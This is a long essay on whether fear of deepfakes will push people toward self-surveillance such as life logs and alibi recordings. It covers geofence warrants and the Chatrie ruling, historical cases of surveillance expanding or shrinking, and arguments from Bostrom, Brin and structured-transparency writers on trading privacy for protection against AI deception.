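A device's signature can't show who was carrying the device. Schneier's *Robert Sawyer's Alibis* describes a low-tech version of this problem. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer wrote in 2002 that he always signs the guest register at tourist attractions in case he ever needs an alibi. Schneier has since been signing registers as "Robert J. Sawyer, Toronto, ON". The man with the log could tie it to himself more firmly by having it record his face, voice or heartbeat, but this would also make the log more intrusive.

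Gaps in the record are a similar problem. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain. But a missing half hour looks the same whether the man was at the doctor's or at the shop window. One of Schneier's readers commented that a recorder isn't an impartial witness if the wearer can turn it off.

A fake can also be undated. If a clip shows a teacher making a racist remark in an unidentifiable room, an alibi for one day won't help her. She would need a record of everything she had said for years, and somebody would have to search it. Another of Schneier's readers wrote that during a custody dispute he was accused of ten years of abuse, and that a device which saved only the last day would have been useless to him.

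### Reasons to doubt the prediction

Sarah Constantin observes in *Attestation* that technology could already give people verifiable records of almost anything they say, yet hardly anybody wants them. Many people worry that gossips, journalists or online critics will distort their words, but they respond by being more careful or speaking in private, and almost never insist on a recording.

Constantin thinks people may fear being misinterpreted more than being misquoted, and even a perfect recording of a joke doesn't stop anyone from taking it seriously. People may also expect critics to judge them by gut feeling regardless of the evidence, or worry that the full context would make them look worse.

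Her observation is a strong reason to doubt that people will rush to record themselves. But a dispute over a deepfake, unlike one over a misread joke, is about whether something happened at all. A life log might settle that, though not for critics who ignore evidence. A criminal charge can also harm someone far more than a distorted quotation can.

Easily made fakes may also reduce the need for alibis, because an incriminating clip does less damage once people distrust video. By early 2026, few US federal judges had seen anyone challenge a recording as a deepfake.

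Wearing a recorder is awkward as well. In *On The Record, All the Time* (Carlson, 2007), a journalist describes commuting with an audio recorder around his neck and a sign warning people about it. Some passengers sat down next to him, then got up and moved. He could have avoided this by recording secretly, but the law professor David Nersessian notes in *Could You Live in a World Where Everything Is Recorded?* (Babson Thought & Action, 2026) that this can be a felony in Massachusetts, for example. Chesney and Citron counted 12 states that made it a crime to intercept communications without everyone's consent, and thought vendors might leave out sound for this reason. A log without sound could show where a politician was, but it would be much less useful against a fake of something she said.

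People may also fear their own records. *Lifelogging under fascism* (2025) is a blog post by someone who logged thousands of visits to bars, restaurants and other places with the app Swarm, but stopped when President Trump's second term began. The blogger now imagines an encrypted life log that three or five trusted friends could release by acting together if the authorities unlawfully detained its owner. This is a demand for protective recording, but for protection against the police rather than forgers.

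### People who recorded themselves for protection

The best-known case is the American artist Hasan Elahi. In 2002, after a false tip that he had stored explosives in Florida, the FBI questioned him repeatedly for about six months. The calendar on his handheld organizer helped him account for his time, and the agents eventually cleared him. He began telling the FBI his travel plans, and later published his location online with thousands of photographs of airports, hotel rooms and other places. A false accusation led him to log his life, as Chesney and Citron would expect. But he had already spent months under investigation, and he also made the log into a work of art, so his case isn't a good guide to what people who merely worry about a deepfake will do.

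People may more often record only part of their lives. One of Schneier's readers said that his wife had threatened to bruise herself and accuse him of domestic violence, so in the months before their divorce he carried a voice recorder whenever he expected to be near her. On most days he deleted everything. He credited the recorder with preventing a false accusation, though we have only his account. He could limit what he recorded because he knew who might accuse him and of what.

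Similarly, drivers buy dashboard cameras to show who caused a crash, and another reader mentioned British cyclists who film their commutes for the same purpose. A dashboard camera mostly films a public road and can record over the footage after an uneventful day. These cameras show that protective recording can become ordinary, but drivers may accept it because they give up very little privacy.

Police body cameras are closer to what Chesney and Citron expected of employers. Officers can't simply decline cameras their department requires, and the footage can clear them of a false complaint or support a true one. But officers have the power to use force, so the public has a better reason to want a record of their work than a company has to record its accountants. What the cameras capture also depends heavily on who can turn them off, and *Lifelogging under fascism* says officers often turn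 theirs off before using force.

### Zachary McCoy's bike ride

A location record can also create the suspicion it is supposed to dispel. Zachary McCoy had cycled three times within an hour past a house in Gainesville, Florida, that was burgled in March 2019, according to Engadget's *Google location data led police to investigate an innocent cyclist* (2020). He tracked his rides with the exercise app Runkeeper, which used Google's location services, so Google had his route. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data on the phones near a crime scene. The data didn't include names at first, but the police became interested in McCoy's and demanded more information.

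In January 2020, Google emailed McCoy that it would release his information unless he went to court within seven days. His parents used some of their savings to hire a lawyer (Android Central, *Google's location tracking made this innocent biker a suspect in a robbery*). The lawyer fought the warrant before Google had identified McCoy, and the police did not pursue the case against him, according to The Markup (2020). NDTV reported that the authorities later said the data would not have been enough to charge anyone.

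McCoy's record failed as an alibi because it accurately placed him near the house. A short extract had put him under suspicion, and the natural way to explain it was to reveal more. The loop was part of his usual route, so several weeks of earlier rides might have made the three passes look innocent. If he hadn't tracked his rides, Google might have had nothing to connect him with the burglary. Keeping a life log for protection carries the same risk, especially for people who live or work near places where crimes happen.

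### What recording devices offer in 2026

In September 2026 Apple released two watches, starting at $399, that can take notes on conversations, according to TechSpot. The wearer can turn on Siri Recap, which listens through the day and writes short summaries, and Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Apple planned to release both features in a test version by the end of the year.

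The journalist Joseph Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, tried Siri Recap and Live Rewind over Thanksgiving weekend and in a café. The watch summarized his chat with a barista, who did not know it was listening. It also summarized the barista's conversations with other customers, including details Cox hadn't consciously heard, and Cox's partner's therapy session. Apple says that Siri Recap gives priority to conversations the wearer takes part in, and advises users to be considerate when others are speaking privately. Live Rewind at least plays a chime, but people nearby get no visible signal that Siri Recap is on and no way to refuse, as Fortuna (2026) points out in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*.

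Siri Recap would provide a poor alibi. It keeps no audio, doesn't label speakers, and pauses when the wearer listens to something through paired headphones. The wearer can edit the summaries, which Apple warns may be wrong, or have them deleted automatically after at most seven days. Apple presents some of these limits as privacy protections, with good reason, since nobody can demand a recording that doesn't exist, but this also means the wearer has no recording to disprove a deepfake. Cox's partner lost some privacy without Cox gaining any useful protection against fakes.

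Cheaper devices keep fuller records. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) describes Bee, a $49.99 pendant or wristband that transcribes the day's conversations, and Omi, an $89 device that summarizes them and writes to-do lists. *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Friend pendant, meant as an emotional companion, was relaunched in July with a voice, a much higher price and a subscription for its memory. *What Meta's Al Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy* (Horsey, 2026) reports that Meta is developing an always-on pendant that would organize conversations at work, with testing due in 2027.

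The makers of these devices promise better memory, tidier notes or companionship, not a defense against false accusations. Cox reports that some tech workers in the San Francisco Bay Area record nearly everything, including romantic dates, which they analyze afterwards. Buyers may have other motives, and a survey of owners would be better evidence than advertising. But if many customers wanted alibis, some companies would presumably advertise that use.

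Chesney and Citron's fear could come true even without a market for alibis. If millions of people let their watches take notes, having no record of an evening will look more suspicious, whatever they bought the watches for. Apple has shipped more than 280 million watches, but only a small share can run the new features, which will not be available in the European Union at first. Nersessian thinks it is "very likely" that people will come to assume they are being recorded.

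### When the police can get the log

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. If obtaining a record counts as a search, the police normally need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is a fair probability of finding evidence. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that customers had no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dialed, because they had voluntarily given this information to a company. Chesney and Citron warned in 2018 that this third-party doctrine would give the police fairly easy access to life logs.

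The U.S. Supreme Court had already begun to limit the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police conduct a search when they get seven days of a phone's location records from a phone company. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned the kind of warrant that had alarmed McCoy.

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police got a geofence warrant for the area within 150 meters of it, and Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty. Google's Location History had recorded his phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 meters. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of this data did not count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share the data with Google.

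On June 29, 2026, the Court rejected both arguments. Justice Kagan's majority opinion compared Location History to a "personal journal" that people consult for their own purposes, even though Google stores it. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result, which made the vote 6–3, but preferred to treat the data as Chatrie's own papers. He called the data an "electronic diary", according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

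A life log is even more like a diary than Location History is, so the police would probably need a warrant to get one from a company, except in an emergency. That makes it less likely that the police would have the easy access Chesney and Citron feared. But a judge can still approve a warrant, and the Court let a lower court decide whether the one in Chatrie's case was valid. Even a ruling that it was invalid probably won't help Chatrie, because courts can admit evidence that the police obtained in good faith.

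Geofence warrants to Google grew from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. But other companies still store locations. The Starbucks app, for example, can collect a customer's precise position, according to the UNC School of Government. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't protect employees whose boss asks to see their log.

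Canada's Supreme Court has not adopted a general third-party doctrine. It held in *R. v. Spencer* (2014) that police conduct a search when they get the name behind an internet address from a provider, and in *R. v. Bykovets* (2024) that asking a company for the address itself is also a search. Canadians can therefore usually argue for privacy in what a company's records reveal about them, while Americans have to show that a new kind of record resembles the location data in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* more than the bank records of the 1970s.

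## Does surveillance introduced for protection ever shrink again?

The *Chatrie* ruling makes it harder for the police to take records from a company, but the company can keep collecting them. Some historical cases fit the ratchet hypothesis, the idea that such collection outlasts the threat that prompted it. Others don't, and a few fit only partly.

### Higgs's theory and its critics

The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the ratchet idea in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* to explain the growth of the US government, not of surveillance. In *Government Growth*, Higgs writes that governments expanded rapidly in both world wars and afterwards reversed much, but not all, of that expansion. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from World War II. A ratchet in Higgs's sense therefore allows for a large retreat, as long as some of the expansion remains.

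An essay published by the Independent Institute gives three reasons why some controls introduced in a crisis usually outlast it. Officials learn during the crisis how to run the new controls. Limited controls make earlier warnings about tyranny look exaggerated. Some people build successful careers inside the new system and come to think well of it. As a result, too few people want the old rights back by the time the danger has passed.

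The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that crises were the main cause of government growth. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he pointed out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs's own figures support Cowen. Between 1913 and 1996, government spending rose from 10.4% to 64.1% of GDP in Sweden, and from 7.5% to 32.4% in the United States. Surveillance could likewise have grown without any emergency, because cameras and data storage became cheap.

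After the September 11 attacks, the law professors Posner and Vermeule challenged the theory more directly in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They objected that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets emergency powers grow but stops them from shrinking, and argued that people would be expected to hesitate before granting a power they knew would be permanent. They attributed the growth of presidential power mostly to long-term changes in technology and population, and noted that individual rights had expanded too. On this view, emergency powers can recede once the danger has passed.

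In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accepted that emergencies can have lasting effects but argued that these are often good. Their examples include the end of slavery and the creation of Social Security. This is a fair caution against treating every permanent change as a loss, but neither example involves surveillance.

Their objection about the missing mechanism seems weaker for databases. The police officers and companies that use a database know what they would lose if someone deleted it. The people whose privacy would improve are scattered and may not know they are in it. The users therefore have a much stronger reason to lobby, which makes a ratchet plausible but doesn't show how often one occurs.

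### What would count as a ratchet

According to History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs insists that the most important legacies of a crisis are institutional and ideological, and that statistics can miss them. He may be right, but this claim makes the theory hard to refute, because even if spending falls back to its old level, a defender can still say that attitudes have changed.

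It is better to decide in advance how to measure the growth of surveillance. A system can grow in scope (the people and purposes it covers), in how long it keeps data, in who may use the data, and in how much monitoring the public expects. This growth is a ratchet if any of these stays above its starting level after the threat fades or a less intrusive defense becomes available.

Function creep is the use of data or a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. It is often part of a ratchet, but a government can also put a system to new uses and later shut it down.

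### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a small token, recorded which other users a person had been near, so that health officials could find people exposed to the coronavirus. The government promised to use the data only to contain the virus, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). By December 21, 2020, more than 70% of residents were taking part, though MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* notes that the government had said it would soon make the system mandatory in public places.

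Two weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the government that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for an investigation. They had already done so in a murder case. This required no new law or decision to widen the system, because an existing police power automatically covered the new data. The opposition leader, Pritam Singh, accused the government of not doing its homework but did not allege dishonesty, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*.

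In February 2021, Singapore's parliament limited police access to contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape, terrorism and drug offenses. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison. Australia had barred police entirely from using data from its own app, but Singapore's government argued in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* that doing the same would not be in the public interest when safety or justice was at stake. The law reduced the power police already had but still allowed more access than the government had originally promised.

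Singapore wound down TraceTogether, its Covid contact-tracing program, in early 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for data used in a murder case. That use was clear function creep, but the collection ended with the emergency. The effect on public expectations is harder to judge. People might now be more used to such tracking, or less willing to believe the next promise about it.

### Section 702 after its expiry date

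An undated Econlib article names American surveillance after September 11 as a modern example of Higgs's ratchet. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good case to check because Congress gave it an expiry date from the start. It lets US intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without a court order for each person. If an American writes to one of these foreigners, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search for it without a warrant.

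The Section 702 program grew out of surveillance that the Bush administration began after the September 11 attacks without going through the special court that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had created. After this became public in 2005, Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008. Every renewal set a new expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

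The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated that there were 89,138 foreign targets in 2013. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) puts the number for 2025 at 349,823, nearly four times as many. Some of the increase may reflect changes in how people communicate, since ODNI counts accounts as separate targets unless it knows they belong to the same person. But Congress also broadened the law in 2024, adding the international drug trade to the purposes of collection and widening the range of companies that can be ordered to help.

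Access to Americans' messages, by contrast, has narrowed, which shows that surveillance can shrink. In March 2022 the government reported more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors tighter limits. The 2024 law tightened control of the FBI and largely stopped it from searching the data solely for evidence of ordinary crimes. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) and the official report. They rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which ODNI describes as a slight increase, but were still 94% lower than in 2022.

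In 2026 Congress moved Section 702's April 20 deadline by 10 days and then by another 45, The Washington Times (2026) reported. On June 11 the House failed to pass a further extension, and the law lapsed the next day, for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). It lapsed because of a dispute over an appointment rather than because the threat had faded. Democrats were blocking an extension because President Trump had made Bill Pulte, whom they considered a loyalist, the acting director of national intelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026).

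The surveillance has nevertheless continued. The special court reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and existing orders remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center puts the expiration date at March 17, 2027. Six days before the law lapsed, two Republican Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

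By mid-July Congress seemed in no hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The pressure returned after the midterm elections, when two senior Democrats on intelligence, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the new members arrived, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, and that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program. More than 25 civil society groups objected. As of November 18, nobody had settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

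If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target after March, which would greatly reduce surveillance. If Congress renews the law, collection will have continued throughout the lapse.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007, South Korea's largest websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. The rule was meant to reduce abuse, on the theory that people behave better when someone can trace them. In 2009 the government extended it to every site with at least 100,000 daily visitors. Users could still display a nickname, but the site had to know who they were and keep that information for a time.

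The measured benefit was small. According to the communications regulator, malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total in 2007 and fell by 0.9 percentage points the following year. Comparing two years can't show that the rule caused even this improvement.

Then, in July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by SK Communications in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. The real-name rule wasn't solely to blame, because Korean sites collected national registration numbers before it existed. But the theft made obvious the danger of storing so much identity data, and the regulator soon announced plans to phase out the rule.

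The Constitutional Court acted first, unanimously striking down the rule in August 2012 as a violation of free speech. Its decision rested partly on the policy's failure. The judges found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, noted that users could move to foreign sites, and counted the risk of leaks against the rule.

The retreat was incomplete, however. A separate identification rule for comments during election campaigns survived a challenge in 2015, and the same court didn't strike it down until 2021. South Koreans must also identify themselves to get a new phone line, now usually with a face scan, so the authorities can often trace an anonymous commenter through a phone number.

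### Britain's two sets of identity cards

Britain has abolished compulsory identity registration twice. It introduced the first cards in 1939 to help with conscription, rationing and security. By 1950, function creep had extended the system to 39 government agencies. That year Clarence Willcock, a motorist, refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticized the police for routinely demanding a wartime document in peacetime. The government scrapped the cards in 1952, although the register continued in the records of the National Health Service.

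The second attempt began after September 11. The Identity Cards Act of 2006 created a national register to hold fingerprints and other personal details, which ministers variously presented as a defense against terrorism, identity fraud and illegal working. In 2007 the tax authority lost two discs containing the records of 25 million people. Opponents of identity cards, including the campaign group NO2ID, could cite the loss as a clear example of what could go wrong with a large government database, even though the discs were unrelated to the cards.

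Both parties in the British coalition that took power in 2010 had promised to abolish the identity cards, and they did so within the year. Only about 15,000 people had one. In February 2011 officials destroyed the hard drives that held the register, so this time the data was eliminated along with the cards. The coalition kept the biometric permits that foreign residents had to carry.

The proposal came back in Britain in 2025 as a digital ID, which the current prime minister has since canceled. The two earlier schemes seem to have prepared opponents to fight this one. If each scheme had made the public more willing to accept the next, the third should have been easier to introduce.

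### India's fraud app

On November 28, 2025, India's telecommunications department ordered phone makers to install a government app, Sanchar Saathi, on every new handset within 90 days and to add it to existing phones through software updates. The app lets people block a stolen phone, report suspicious calls, and check whether anyone has registered a line in their name. It was meant to fight phone fraud in general, so AI impersonation was at most part of the reason for the order.

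The order required that users be unable to disable the app's functions. Opposition politicians and digital rights groups called this a route to mass surveillance, partly because the app could ask for access to calls and messages. Apple reportedly planned not to comply. The communications minister then said people could delete the app, which contradicted the order. On December 3, two days after the order became widely known, the government withdrew it.

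Indian officials said the requirement was no longer necessary because so many people were installing the app voluntarily, with 600,000 registering in a single day. That explanation was convenient for a government retreating under pressure, and publicity from the dispute probably caused many of those registrations. The app remains available. The government also kept a less familiar order, issued the same day as the app requirement, that told messaging services to tie each account to an active SIM card.

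### Meta's return to face recognition

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would stop recognizing faces in photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometrics. But the company said face recognition could still be valuable for verifying identity and preventing impersonation.

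Meta acted on that idea in October 2024. Scammers were putting celebrities' faces into advertisements, sometimes with deepfakes, so Meta began comparing faces in suspicious ads with the profile pictures of public figures. It planned to enroll about 50,000 of them automatically and let them opt out. It also began testing video selfies for people locked out of their accounts. Meta says it deletes the face data from each comparison immediately, whether or not it finds a match.

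The new system is much smaller than the old one and has a better justification, so Meta didn't simply restore what it had dropped. But deleting a billion templates didn't stop Meta from keeping the technology until a more acceptable use came along, which was protecting people from scams.

Meta left Britain, the European Union, South Korea, Illinois and Texas out of its first trials of this protection because it lacked regulatory clearance or faced strict biometric laws there. In 2025 it extended the protection to Britain and the EU but asked public figures there to opt in. These rules delayed the return of face recognition and gave people more control over it, but they didn't prevent it.

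### What the reversals have in common

Four conditions recur in the retreats, and South Korea's is the clearest case of all four together:

| Retreat | Court or legal pressure | Visible failure | Low cost of removal | Organized opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2012 | Court struck the rule down | Little effect on abuse, huge data theft | Yes, sites could stop checking | Yes |
| Britain, 2010–11 | No | Lost discs from another database | Yes, about 15,000 cards | Yes, including both governing parties |
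| India, 2025 | No ruling | None needed | Yes, phone makers had barely started | Yes, with resistance from Apple |
| Meta, 2021 | $650 million settlement | Legal and public criticism | Fairly low | Yes |

A court can force a government to act when it would rather wait, but only South Korea's retreat depended on one. Failure and opposition are not enough by themselves, since Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 despite 278,000 improper searches and determined critics. The likely difference is how much the government would lose by giving the program up. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, by the government's count, Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. No institution depended nearly as much on Britain's 15,000 cards.

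A bank or government can drop an identity check fairly easily during a trial, but once other services are built around it, removing it means replacing them too. The first British register suggests that a government may withdraw the identity card at that stage but keep the records.

These cases can't show how often surveillance shrinks, because they are not a representative sample. Journalists and campaigners remember dramatic reversals and abuses, but few people notice when a database quietly closes or stays open. Contact-tracing apps would allow a fairer test, because many countries introduced one within months of each other, against the same threat, and that emergency ended. Australia closed its app in 2022, and Britain and Germany stopped operating theirs in 2023. A researcher could list every national app and record whether the government deleted the data, kept it for another purpose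 or reused the system. This would measure what happened to pandemic tracking, but not to bank checks or face recognition, where the threat is still growing.

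## Must protection from AI deception cost privacy?

Institutions rarely give up surveillance they depend on, so it matters whether protecting people from AI deception requires surveillance at all. Some writers think people will lose privacy anyway, either because safety requires it or because AI makes surveillance so cheap. Others would accept being watched if they could also watch whoever is watching them. More hopeful writers think better tools can often protect people without reducing their privacy. This last view is more convincing for payment fraud, where several old-fashioned checks need almost no new data, than for finding new deepfakes of oneself.

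### Surveillance as the price of safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most extreme case for surveillance in 2019. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued progress may produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilization very likely, unless societies get much better at policing and governing themselves. In one of his scenarios, people learn to make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries.

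Bostrom finds gentler responses too weak. Censorship can't stop someone from rediscovering the method, and a ban on glass isn't feasible. Punishment doesn't deter everyone, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the consequences. The remaining option is to watch everybody closely enough to stop anyone who is preparing an attack.

Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software examines the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The system blurs intimate body parts, can withhold names and faces until an investigation needs them, and monitors the officers too. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP in total.

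Bostrom doesn't recommend building this surveillance system. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what it would take to contain such a technology. He grants that the same system could protect a dictator from rebellion, but he doubts that governments could act in time if they waited for the danger to appear. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, which is surely true, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people.

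His argument doesn't carry over to fraud. One in a million people worldwide is about 8,000 people. If surveillance stopped 99% of them, the other 80 could still destroy 80 cities, so only near-perfect prevention would be enough. A bank that stopped 99% of deepfake fraud would have solved most of its problem and could refund the remaining victims.

Bostrom draws a similar distinction. When damage builds up slowly, as with global warming, a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Fraud is more like pollution in this respect, although a scammer abroad is harder to find than a factory. A deepfake that started a war would be closer to Bostrom's scenarios, but scanning bank customers' faces wouldn't prevent it.

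### Surveillance that may be coming anyway

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with the cost of surveillance rather than the risk of catastrophe. In its example, paying police officers to read the phone records of everyone in the area after a murder in Los Angeles would be wasteful, but if AI can read them for pennies, it might make sense to check a hundred times as many.

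AI can also work out things people never disclosed. The essay cites a 2018 study in which software correctly guessed people's sexual orientation from dating photos about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for humans and 50% for chance. Critics replied that the software was mostly detecting how people styled themselves. Even so, people who had relied on strangers not noticing such signs would lose some privacy.

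The essay predicts that fear of terrorism and of conflict between great powers will bring in mass surveillance, which will then be put to lesser uses. It therefore recommends that governments make exposure less harmful by watching the people who operate these systems, punishing those who abuse them, and relaxing rules that most people break. For example, if the speed limit enforced in practice is 20 miles per hour above the posted one, a state that tracks every car will have to change the law or fine nearly everybody.

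Several readers of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* disagreed. One wanted to keep "some sand in the gears of government", so that a bad government can't do harm too quickly. Another asked why accepting surveillance for one purpose should remove the legal barriers to using it for others. Two past cases give the second objection some support. Singapore shut down its contact tracing, and biometric laws delayed Meta's return to face recognition.

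Relaxing the rules would also do little for someone framed by a deepfake. A more tolerant society might stop punishing minor speeding, but it would still punish assault, and an innocent man accused of it would need to show that the video was fake.

### Watching the watchers

The science fiction writer David Brin offered a different answer in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. In the first chapter, "The Challenge of an Open Society", he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can view any street camera and those at police headquarters, while homes remain private.

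Brin thinks that banning the cameras would only make them smaller and better hidden, so the rich and powerful would still have them. He would rather let everyone look. In his view, societies correct their mistakes through criticism, which their leaders hate, so the public has to be able to see what leaders are doing.

In the second city, a man framed by a deepfake could look up footage of where he really was. But a scammer could use the same cameras to copy as many faces and routines as he wanted. Brin himself asks whether convicted criminals should have access, since they could use the cameras to follow someone home.

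Schneier (2008) objects in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that mutual disclosure doesn't help when one side has far more power. A police officer who sees a driver's ID can search databases or start a file on him, but the driver gains no comparable power from seeing the officer's ID. Likewise, a woman whose bank scans her passport gains little from seeing the manager's. She would benefit more from knowing who has opened her file and when the bank will delete it.

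Schneier still wants cameras pointed at people in authority. In 2005 Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective who questioned him later denied under oath having done so. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury. Crespo was guilty of the shooting, but without the recording a court would probably have believed the detective.

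In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) named this kind of recording from below, using the French for "under" and "watch". In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras and screens in the streets and shops of a large Canadian city. Passersby often accepted being filmed, but security and sales staff generally did not. Objections were strongest in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewelry stores. Staff were more tolerant when the wearer seemed to be filming on an employer's orders. These were performances rather than controlled experiments, but they suggest that a right to record back would need legal protection.

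Mann and colleagues also worried that everyone recording everyone might "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure". People in power could use the extra recordings too.

Recording from both sides makes faking footage harder, because a forger would have to make two independent recordings agree. In *Our surveillance society needs a dose of integrity to be reliable*, Gans and Mann (2015) proposed that a shop that bans customers from filming should lose the right to use its own footage as evidence. They also suggested streaming surveillance footage to a trusted outside group so that the owner couldn't alter it or deny it existed, but that would create another copy of everybody's image. Sending only hashes of the footage would expose tampering without sharing the pictures, though the owner could still delete the footage.

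### When the trade-off is false

The legal scholar Jane Bambauer questioned the trade-off between protection and privacy in a 2016 essay for the UCLA Law Review. She used the idea of a Pareto frontier, the set of options where getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another. New technology can move the frontier, and she used the term "Pareto frontier fallacy" for the mistake of arguing as if it hadn't. For example, police once had to listen to everything or nothing, but a device could call for help only when it recognized a scream or a gunshot.

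Bambauer's essay imagines a bracelet, launched in 2026, that films everything around the wearer and deletes the footage after a week unless the wearer saves it. She doesn't argue for less recording and expects good design and good manners to prevent most of the harm, though she admits that this is wishful thinking. Apple's new watch supports her doubts, because it summarized someone else's therapy session even though it deleted the audio.

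*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) worked out the idea in more detail. Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that the right people learn what they need and nothing else. It has five parts, illustrated here with credit scoring. Open University's *Structured Transparency* quotes the paper on three of them, and the table fills in the other two.

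| Part | In credit scoring |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Banks calculate a score without pooling customers' records |
| Output privacy | A lender can't work back from the score to the records |
| Input verification | Signatures show that nobody has altered the records |
| Output verification | Auditors check the scoring for fairness without making the algorithm public |
| Flow governance | Rules settle who may ask for a score and who may change the system |

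Such systems have to overcome what OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* calls the copy, bundling and recursive enforcement problems. Anyone who receives data can copy it. One fact often comes bundled with others, as when someone shows a passport to prove their age. And someone has to check on whoever enforces the rules.

Trask and colleagues consider these barriers "less fundamental than they often appear", because cryptography now makes it possible to reveal one fact without revealing others that used to come with it. For example, a personhood credential is meant to let people prove they are human without giving their names. But Trask and colleagues also say their tools are not complete solutions. Even with cryptography, people have to decide who should learn what.

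Supporters also apply the approach beyond everyday data. *Security without Dystopia* mentions calls for monitoring against bioterrorism and rogue AI, and rejects the idea that people must choose between invasive surveillance and insecurity. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues suggest similar tools to let outsiders audit AI systems and verify sources.

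### What the disagreement depends on

Bostrom's case depends on a threat so grave that a single failure to stop it is intolerable. AI fraud is serious, but people can recover from most of it, so a defense that misses some cases can still be the better choice if it collects much less data.

Brin and Schneier disagree about whether watchers can be held to account. Crespo's recording shows that they can be, but he needed a secret device to make it and a lawyer to present it. Bank customers are usually in a weaker position because they can't see what happens to their data.

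The difficult question for structured transparency is whether a narrowly targeted tool will later be broadened. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026), a design for democratic decision-making software, argues that a later decision can reverse a ban on surveillance but not "an architectural impossibility". Google's handling of location histories partly supports this. After moving them onto people's own phones, Google said it could no longer answer geofence warrants. But it could move them back with a software update, so the design is better described as an obstacle to surveillance than as an impossibility.

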